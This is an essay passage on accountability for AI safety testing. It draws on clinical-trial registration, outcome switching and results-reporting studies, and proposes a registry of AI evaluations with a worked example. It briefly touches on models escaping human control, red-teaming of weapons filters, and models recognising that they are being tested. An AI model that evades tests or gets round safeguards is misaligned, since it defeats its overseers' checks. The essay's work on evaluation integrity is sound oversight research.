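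Anthropic's power to end METR's access may be the most serious objection, though Gyges treats it as the least. Friends can write honest reviews, but only of evidence they are allowed to see. The November investigation was meant to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a form of operational dependence that Anthropic's own criteria are supposed to rule out.

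METR cannot hold up a release or a report. By contrast, when *JAMA* required an independent analysis, it could refuse a paper that lacked one. If Anthropic disliked METR's questions, it could publish its report without a review, unless its policy or a law required one.

Reviewers' small size is another limit. Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can answer a well-defined question, as the November investigation showed, but they can't watch everything a company does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. More evaluators could share the workload and would reduce the influence of any one friendly reviewer. But if Anthropic chooses all of them, each will know that another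 can replace it. It would be fairer if someone else picked the evaluators, or if Anthropic committed to a fixed term of access that it couldn't cut short because of a critical report.

### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Readers would need to trust METR less if they could see what METR saw. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before the November reports. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

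Cotra starts from the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. An accountant can check a balance sheet against accepted rules, but a reviewer of a risk report has to decide what the rules should be. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust them to get every difficult judgement right.

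She expects several benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety practices, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that leave out the practical details. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators. If Nadia publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy one, so a developer risks little by hiring the friendliest reviewer.

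Cotra's example is METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

The November investigation is a much harder case for Cotra's proposal. The first benefit she names is that companies would learn from one another's safety work, but Anthropic made its redactions to keep competitors from learning how it was speeding up its research. Both positions are reasonable, since a good method for monitoring agents is worth copying and a method for speeding up AI development may not be. They are hard to reconcile because evidence of how fast a company is moving, and why, partly reveals how it reached that speed.

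Anthropic could reduce that conflict without removing it. It could release some of the redacted figures after a delay, once they were less useful to competitors. It could let a second evaluator read the full evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. For a claim such as "not yet by a factor of 2", it could publish the estimate and its uncertainty without describing the methods behind the speed-up. Adding a second evaluator seems the most useful of these options, because METR's own team did not all agree on how to interpret the evidence.

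*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on several companies' models. The questions would stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them, but the results could be published. Until such organisations exist, companies could agree on shared methods for public tests and sign a joint report of the results. The proposal follows the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because a good rating is valuable to them.

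The comparison works best for models already on sale. Just as a crash tester can buy a car without the manufacturer's permission, Nadia can pay to use a public model. But the August and November reports were largely about unreleased models and companies' internal records, and she can't buy access to those.

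## Registering clinical trials before the results are known

Outside reviewers such as METR usually arrive after a developer has chosen and run its tests. They can question what is in the report, but they may never hear about a test that the developer dropped. Medical journals and lawmakers faced the same problem with drug trials, and responded by making sponsors register their plans before the results were known. The sponsor still chooses the question, runs the trial and writes the paper, but outsiders can compare the paper with the registered plan.

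### What a registry entry reveals

Suppose the company in the invented blood pressure trial had registered it on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry and the world's largest. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) lists what an entry must contain: the trial's purpose, design and locations, who may take part, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The company's entry might say that it plans to enrol 400 patients and that the primary outcome is the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks.

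The drug then does no better than placebo at 12 weeks, although it looked better at six. Ruth, the company's statistician, has the tables for both results. Tom, the hired writer, could draft a paper that presents the six-week result as the main finding. Someone reading only the paper would have no reason to suspect that the company had switched outcomes, but could find out by looking up the entry. Editing the entry would not hide the switch, because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions.

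If the company publishes nothing, the entry still shows that the trial took place. Anyone collecting the evidence on the drug can see that results are missing for 400 patients and ask the company for them. The researchers who found 23 unpublished antidepressant trials needed the FDA's files to learn that the trials existed. A registry lets anyone find such trials, provided that sponsors register them.

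A registry entry needs to be specific and filed before the results are known. An entry that named "blood pressure" as the outcome, without saying when it would be measured, would fit the six-week result as well as the 12-week one. If the company registered the trial after Ruth had made her tables, it could name blood pressure at six weeks. Registration also doesn't stop a sponsor from planning an unfair trial, such as one that gives a rival drug at too low a dose.

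Researchers may still change their plans for good reasons. CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting trials, allows them to change an outcome after the trial starts if the paper declares and explains the change.

### From the journals' condition to the 2017 rule

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry opened in 2000, but registrations lagged. In 2004, ICMJE, the committee of journal editors, announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that, from 2005, this meant registering before the first participant enrolled. The editors had no legal power over researchers, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals. Turner and colleagues report that the registration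 rate then rose by 73% in five months.

Registering a trial's plan does not oblige anyone to reveal the results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 therefore required sponsors of certain trials to post a results summary on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal had published the results. *Transparency in ovarian cancer clinical trial results* dates the registry's results section to 2008. Sponsors have a year to post the summary after the "primary completion date", when researchers measure the primary outcome in the last participant for the last time.

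For almost a decade, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 settled this by tying coverage to specific registry fields, such as the type of product and the phase of the trial. It also clarified the deadlines and which sponsors could ask for a delay.

According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, and the requirements of the Act and its rule did not apply to most of them. The requirements exclude phase 1 drug trials (usually the first in people), small feasibility studies of devices, trials of behavioural treatments, and studies that only observe patients.

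### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin provide the most dramatic figures in favour of registration. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

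All of the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations they checked. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But they say their study cannot show that registration was the cause.

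"Registered" also meant registered before publication, a much weaker standard than registration before the first patient enrolled. By the study's start dates, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened, so their researchers could have registered them years after they started.

The outcomes measured also changed. By a count of the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can often shift such measures without preventing any deaths. But this change can't explain the whole fall in the share of trials showing a benefit, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, seven of 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with one of 21 later ones.

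The best evidence for registration in the study is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome, they could have led their papers with one of these benefits, and the share of positive papers might have stayed close to its old level. This shows how often researchers could have switched outcomes, although it doesn't prove that they did so before 2000.

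Applying the 8% figure to drug companies' trials would also be a mistake, because companies tend to test treatments they expect to succeed. The figure is low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Newer antidepressants

In a 2022 follow-up study, Turner and colleagues used FDA files to examine companies' own trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. They compared these 30 trials, which included 13,747 patients, with trials of the 12 older drugs from their original study. They counted a trial as openly reported if the published version agreed with the FDA's verdict.

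| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Unfavourable trials reported openly | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The counts of unfavourable older trials differ by one from those in the 2008 study.)

Companies had become much more open about unsuccessful trials, but they still hid or disguised about half of them. Journal articles overstated the older drugs' benefit by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. For the two drugs approved in 2013, Turner and colleagues found no sign of bias.

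Of the eight unfavourable trials that companies did not report openly, six were never published. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a paper that combined them. That paper also handled dropouts differently from the planned main analysis, and this produced a significant result, which the abstract reported. The paper did not report that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of its results section.

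The study's list of trials gives a more direct clue about registration than the comparison between old and new drugs. Eight of the 15 unfavourable trials had a registry number. Companies published all eight and reported six of them openly. Of the seven trials without a number, companies reported one openly and left the other six unpublished.

This pattern is consistent with registration discouraging companies from withholding trial results, but companies may also have been more likely to register trials they already planned to publish. Journals ask for a registry number, so a company has to register a trial it means to publish and has less reason to register one it has decided not to publish. Five of the seven unregistered trials also tested the same drug, vilazodone, so they may reflect the habits of one development programme.

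Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement. They admit that companies might have improved anyway, because lawsuits and a series of critical studies had drawn so much attention to antidepressants in particular. The follow-up covers only four drugs and leaves out side effects.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registration exposes selective reporting, but authors still have an incentive to do it as long as journals prefer positive results. The Registered Report format removes much of that incentive. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before doing the study, outside experts review the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

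*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A 96% success rate is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to be right about almost everything they test. But part of the gap may come from the choice of questions. Researchers may pick the new format for risky ideas, or for earlier findings they doubt, since the journal will publish the result either way. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in bias only "a plausible factor".

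More than 300 journals in various fields offered Registered Reports by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them. Drug trials seem well suited to the format, since their sponsors already have to write a detailed protocol.

### Switched outcomes that journals let through

Trial registrations are often late or vague. Turner and colleagues point out that many journals that require advance registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) note in *RegCheck* that many registrations contain too little detail to tell whether the researchers departed from them.

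Even a good registry entry has little effect if the published paper doesn't follow it and nobody objects. In late 2015, a team at Oxford tested whether anybody would object. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with each trial's plan as it stood before the trial began. They used the protocol where they could find one and the registry entry otherwise. If a paper declared a change of outcome, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

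Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five per trial.

The 87% figure overstates the problem, because it includes trials that were missing only one secondary outcome. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 papers (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies checked whether the switch favoured a statistically significant result, and it did in half the trials.

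The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. What happened next depended almost entirely on the journal:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *NEJM* | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, by which time many of a paper's readers would have moved on. *JAMA*, which had stopped requiring an outside statistician two years earlier, told the team that errors in registry entries were mainly up to the people who run the registries to fix. *NEJM* said, correctly, that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry entry, but each comparison took the team between one and seven hours.

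Both journals also said that they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers had included many unplanned ones. *NEJM* examined one of the letters in detail and told journalists that the team had made several mistakes. According to Goldacre and colleagues, the editors had themselves confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

The editors of *Annals* made the most thoughtful objection, arguing that plans can turn out to be wrong and that advance specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also thought registry entries were often vague or out of date. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason not to report a change. The Oxford team changed its own plan several times, for example by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and reported this in its paper.

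### Results that never arrive

The legal duty to post results has also had limited success. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, concluded that compliance was poor and not improving. They used software to search the whole registry and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under the 2017 rule. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%).

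A 2015 study found that only 13.4% of trials reported within a year, so the rule may have helped. But DeVito and colleagues point out that the earlier study included trials the Act did not cover, which makes the two figures hard to compare.

Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government, after adjusting for other differences between the trials. This may be surprising given the history of antidepressants. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports a similar divide in France, where registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones.

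Much of the missing information is therefore probably due to neglect. A drug company can employ people to file results, while a professor who runs one trial may not know about the deadline. But in the American study, overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. That would make sense if companies post most results routinely and hold back a few on purpose, although the study did not cover what the missing results were.

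An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results on the registry for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline. About 70% therefore had results, compared with 64% in 2019, though the two analyses selected trials differently. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It followed up with formal letters to some sponsors, including two biotech companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

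In April 2026, the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in Britain, announced that more studies than ever were on a public registry (*New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published*). But for two thirds of the studies completed in 2023, researchers had not published their results or had not told the authority that they had.

A legal duty to report results seems to make some difference even when nobody is fined. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, and found summary results on the registry for 46%. It contrasts this with 77% for trials covered by American reporting mandates. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the mandates may not explain the whole gap.

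### RegCheck

Software can spot an overdue trial because the law sets a deadline and the registry shows whether results have been posted. To find a switched outcome, somebody has to compare the registry entry closely with the published paper, and few people do. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

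Their tool, RegCheck, uses a language model to reduce the work. A reviewer enters a trial's registry number, uploads the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the primary outcome or the sample size. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item. The language model then judges whether the paper deviates from the plan, agrees with it, or doesn't contain enough information to tell. RegCheck shows the passages behind each judgement, so the reviewer can check it without going through both documents.

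Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trial of a diabetes drug. The registered primary outcome was the average change in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over time. The trial's paper instead reported how many patients got their HbA1c below 7%. A tired reviewer could easily miss the difference, but a drug can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The tool also flagged that the trial had enrolled 212 patients instead of 300. The paper had disclosed this and attributed it to slow recruitment, so a person would still have to decide which deviations mattered.

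RegCheck compares the two documents using fixed instructions, whereas an ordinary chatbot's answer might change with the wording of the request. By default, RegCheck judges each item separately so that one mistake doesn't affect the next. It can also run entirely on the reviewer's own computer, which avoids sending a confidential manuscript to a chatbot company that might keep it.

Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool's accuracy. In the invented example, it could not find the registered secondary outcome in the paper, and reported "insufficient evidence" instead of claiming that the authors had dropped it. That caution is sensible, but the reviewer still has to confirm the kind of omission that registration is supposed to expose. The tool also can't make up for a vague registry entry. Even if it works well, it would have changed little at the two journals that rejected all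 the Oxford team's letters, because their editors already knew about the discrepancies.

### When registration works

The journals' condition got trials registered, which the 1997 law had struggled to do, because researchers wanted to be published and editors could refuse them. It did much less to make papers match their registered plans, because editors rarely rejected a paper for departing from its plan. An editor can check for a registry number in seconds, and many accepted the number alone.

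The strongest results come when someone with the power to reject a study's plan reads it before the data exist. The FDA did this for the antidepressant trials, and journals that publish Registered Reports do something similar when they approve a study's methods. A public registry has no reviewer with that power. It depends on volunteers like the Oxford team, who can complain but can't force anyone to respond.

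Registration also works only for trials that enter the registry. None of the six antidepressant trials that companies never published had a registry number, so a doctor searching ClinicalTrials.gov would not have found them. Turner and colleagues found them in the files of a regulator that companies had to go through to sell the drug.

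## Registering AI safety tests before they are run

An AI developer can run a safety evaluation on its own computers in an afternoon, and rerun it with new prompts if it dislikes the result. Drug companies can't repeat a trial so quietly, because a trial takes months and involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee. A registry of AI evaluations would give outsiders a dated plan to compare with the system card, much as ClinicalTrials.gov lets them compare a trial's plan with the published paper.

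### What an entry would need to fix

An entry has to identify the exact version of the model, because a developer may keep training it while the tests run. It also has to state whether the safeguards are on, because otherwise the developer can publish whichever result looks better. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed developers' safety reports and found that they rarely gave results both with and without safeguards.

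The entry should name a specific threat, since a label as broad as "biological risk" would fit almost any test, and list every test and variant the developer plans to run. It should also fix the effort put into drawing out the model's abilities: the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of computing, and the time staff may spend improving the prompts. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, success rates kept rising with the token allowance, so a developer that sets the allowance after seeing early results has some control over the score.

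A test's registry entry should also state what happens when two graders disagree about harm. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. One of them had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in their own field.

The last items to register are the threshold and the decision that each result triggers. If a developer hasn't registered the decision in advance, it can report a worrying score accurately and then argue that the score doesn't matter.

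Suppose Maya's team, now at an invented developer, is about to test a model called K. On 2 March it registers this plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | K, in the version saved on 1 March, with safeguards off |
| Threat | K significantly helps someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a known biological weapon |
| Test | 40 laboratory questions that an outside organisation wrote and keeps; one prompt, no variants |
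| Effort | Ten attempts per question, with web search and up to 1 million tokens each; one week of improving the prompt on separate practice questions |
| Scoring | Two biologists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them; K solves a question if both accept at least one of its ten answers |
| Thresholds | 40% and 60% of questions solved |
| Decisions | Below 40%: release with the usual safeguards. From 40% to below 60%: study human participants before release. 60% or more: add filters and access controls before release |
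| Permitted change | The team may drop questions that have leaked onto the internet, but must report the score with and without them. If the two scores lead to different decisions, the stricter one applies |

K solves 24 of the 40 questions, exactly 60%. The team then discovers that two of those 24 had appeared on a student forum, with answers, before K's training ended. Without them, K's score is 22 out of 38, or 58%.

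Dropping the two questions is reasonable, because K may have remembered the answers. It also helps the developer, because it takes K below the upper threshold. Under the plan, the developer publishes both scores, explains the leak and adds the filters. If it had registered nothing, it could have published a score of 58% and a threshold of 60%, and readers would not have known there was anything to ask about.

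### One pass out of five

Maya's team registered a single prompt. Suppose K is dangerous and the team had instead tried five versions of the test, each with a 20% chance of passing K anyway. If the results are independent, K fails all five with probability 0.8^5, about 33%, so it has about a 67% chance of passing at least one. If the developer reports only a pass, readers will think a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing, when the developer's procedure gave it a 67% chance.

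How badly this misleads readers depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose half of such models are dangerous, and a safe model passes each version 90% of the time:

| What the reader knows | Chance that K is dangerous |
|---|---|
| K passed the only version the developer ran | 18% |
| K passed at least one of five versions | 40% |
| K passed one version and failed four | Over 99% |

A reader who saw only the pass would put the chance that K is dangerous at 18%, but the developer, who has all five results, should be almost certain that it is.

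Real versions of a test are seldom independent, because they usually share questions, graders and software. If all five versions always gave the same result, the chance of at least one pass would stay at 20%. If they all agreed half the time and varied independently the other half, the chance would be about 44%, midway between 20% and the 67% for fully independent versions. It can also rise above 67% if the versions miss different problems, so that a model that fails one tends to pass another. Readers can't estimate the chance of a pass unless they know how many versions the developer ran and how much those versions had in common.

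The plan must also specify how the developer will combine the results. With five independent versions and the same probabilities, treating any failure as a sign of danger would let through only about 0.03% of dangerous models but flag 41% of safe ones. Requiring at least two failures would let through 0.7% of dangerous models and flag 8% of safe ones. Either rule is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

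### What safety frameworks fix in advance

Developers already make some of these choices in their safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities in advance and, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, set conditions for halting development or deployment. The frameworks specify the threat and, more loosely, the threshold and the decision, but they don't have to specify the tests.

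Anthropic's framework used to be more specific, but in October 2024 the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The company also dropped some fixed rules on testing effort, such as using 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities.

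These are good reasons, but the old rules had made failures visible. In the same month, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of them. Its latest evaluations had finished three days late, staff had replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified, and some tests had left out basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It could identify them because the policy set specific requirements, and a looser policy gives staff and outsiders less to check.

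Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains the closest thing to a registered plan. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a target date of 1 January 2027, said it had moderate confidence of success, and promised to judge this by comparing the two sets of findings. On 19 October, it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September.

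Anyone can compare the February text with the October result, which system cards usually don't allow. But the February goal didn't specify which bounties would count, or how the company would decide which findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Both choices could affect the result. The company also logs changes to its goals, sometimes with reasons. In one entry, Anthropic (2026) explained that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within one to two years.

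No AI developer appears to have publicly registered a safety evaluation before running it, and no registry for such plans appears to exist. Two proposals come close. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments record how developers tested their models and what they found, but not what they had planned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority, which could screen the plans automatically. The aim is to prevent forbidden research, especially when it is accidental, so registration would not by itself reveal a test that a developer ran but left out of its safety report.

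### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and has since changed two of its thresholds, one of them twice.

The threshold for automated AI research changed most. The February version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and that doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress. For example, if a year's progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

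On 8 July Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old pace, they would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI. The company wanted the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

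In May, it had also changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a specialist from a small pool, perhaps hundreds worldwide. The company said it made the change to track the danger it was most worried about more closely. Thezvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring the other ways a model could help.

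The July change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, so staff had probably seen much of the evidence they would judge under the change. In medicine, researchers would have to declare a similar change to a trial's main outcome in their paper. Anthropic declared both this change and the May one near the front of the August report.

If Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it, the attempt failed within four months. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed it already. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the July wording and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, the company itself announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold.

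The July definition leaves a lot open, because the company can meet the threshold either by observing a doubled rate of progress or by expecting one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the filing relied on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole. But readers can't easily tell whether new evidence changed the company's mind after August or whether the company started giving more weight to its expectations. A registered plan would have named the measurements that decide the question and who makes the forecast.

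The August report contains one number that could serve this purpose. Anthropic introduced a test called CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, and thezvi reports that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Because the threshold and the score were published together, outsiders can't know whether Anthropic chose the threshold before it saw the score. The 85% threshold is now on record for the next model, but it will be comparable only if the company keeps the same problems. Anthropic had already removed those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably, and removing more would make 85% harder to reach.

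### Whether changing a threshold breaks a promise

Thezvi accepts that a developer with good evidence may relax its rules, but argues that this should be much harder when a model is about to cross a threshold. The original idea was that if X happened, the company would do Y. He now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will rewrite the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he had already criticised the February rewrite for abandoning many earlier commitments.

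The company's defenders think rigid promises also do harm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave commitments in place that it won't follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the rewrite, argues that people should judge each change on its merits, and that companies afraid of criticism for every revision will write less ambitious policies.

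Both sides could accept a rule that the threshold in force when a developer starts testing a model applies to that model, and any new threshold applies from the next one. If the developer thought the old threshold was wrong, it could publish the verdict under both and explain which it had acted on. The company could still change its mind, but the change would not decide the verdict on a model already being tested. Anthropic has the records to do this, since it keeps its old versions online and logs the differences.

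### When the test changes between releases

Developers keep changelogs for their policies, but they may disclose a change in how they run a test only in a footnote. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was long a standard way to compare models. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.5, it averaged the results over five runs. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 runs, then returned to five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks and averaged over four runs.

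The number of tasks in a test can by itself change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 350 tasks and would fail every task that a developer leaves out. Its score is 70.0% out of 500, 71.6% out of 489 and 73.4% out of 477. New models sometimes beat old ones by less than these differences. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic put scores from several companies' models in one table, though only the scores for its own Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable with each other.

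Developers may have innocent reasons for such changes. If three of ten runs crash in the week before a launch, few people will want to delay it to repeat them. But developers also use tests of ability to judge danger, so a change in set-up could affect a safety verdict. An entry could let the developer improve the test on the condition that the developer runs the old and new versions side by side for one release, so readers could see how much of the change in score came from the test.

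### Guidelines for randomised trials

Some safety tests resemble drug trials. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a dangerous experiment, researchers can give a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers access to the model and compare the two halves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 rules for such studies. Under these rules, researchers should register the plan in advance, keep a public history of its versions, report whether they followed it, and explain departures as they happen. They should also keep the model version and the scoring fixed during the study. If they have to change the scoring, they should report the results under both the old and new methods.

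The guidelines also recommend that outsiders confirm the registration was complete and dated before data collection began. They warn that registration gives weak protection if researchers don't disclose the outcomes.

One of the rules could backfire in a safety evaluation. The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for a claim that AI has an effect, because the field is new and a false finding could set a bad precedent. That caution is sensible in a study of whether AI improves office work, but in a study of biological weapons, missing an effect is the worse mistake. With 175 volunteers in each group, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.005, the chance falls to about 50%, and getting back to 80% takes nearly 300 volunteers per group.

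The guidelines tell researchers to recruit enough people for the stricter level, and to consider methods designed to show that an effect is small. A developer that wants to claim its model is safe should therefore register the largest effect it would consider harmless and show that the true effect is smaller. Finding no significant effect would not be enough, since a small study can nearly always produce that result.

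Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. The guidelines also don't cover benchmark tests, which involve no volunteers, so they leave out much of what appears in a system card.

### Daily updates, new dangers and leaked plans

Developers could object that their models change too quickly for registration. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a model may go through many versions in the weeks before release. A developer could register its plan during training and add the model version on the day testing starts. If training then continued, the developer could file a dated note and repeat a fixed part of the tests on the version it releases. The paperwork would have to be light. Anthropic found in 2024 that a rule requiring evaluations every three months led its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and it lengthened the interval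 to six months.

Much safety testing is also exploratory. Staff talk to a new model for days to see what it does, and no plan could list what they will find. They wouldn't need to register this work, because the registry would only have to cover tests that the developer intends to cite as evidence of safety. Unregistered findings could still count as evidence of danger. If Maya noticed by chance that K was good at some unlisted step in making a weapon, the developer would have to take the finding seriously. The developer could also mention a chance finding that K was bad at the step, labelled as unplanned, but could not lower K's risk rating because of it.

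The same rule allows for new threats, which were Anthropic's main reason for giving up prespecified tests, because a developer could add a test at any time, dated the day it was added. Old tests are a harder problem. Li and colleagues note that a once-valid test can become misleading, for example as the forms and targets of hate speech change, and that researchers have no agreed way to revise or retire tests. A registry could at least record when and why a developer dropped a test.

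The objection about secrecy is more serious. If a published plan contains the test questions, a model may learn the answers in training. If it lists the attacks the developer will try, criminals learn which attacks will go untested. Even a general description could help a model recognise that it is being tested.

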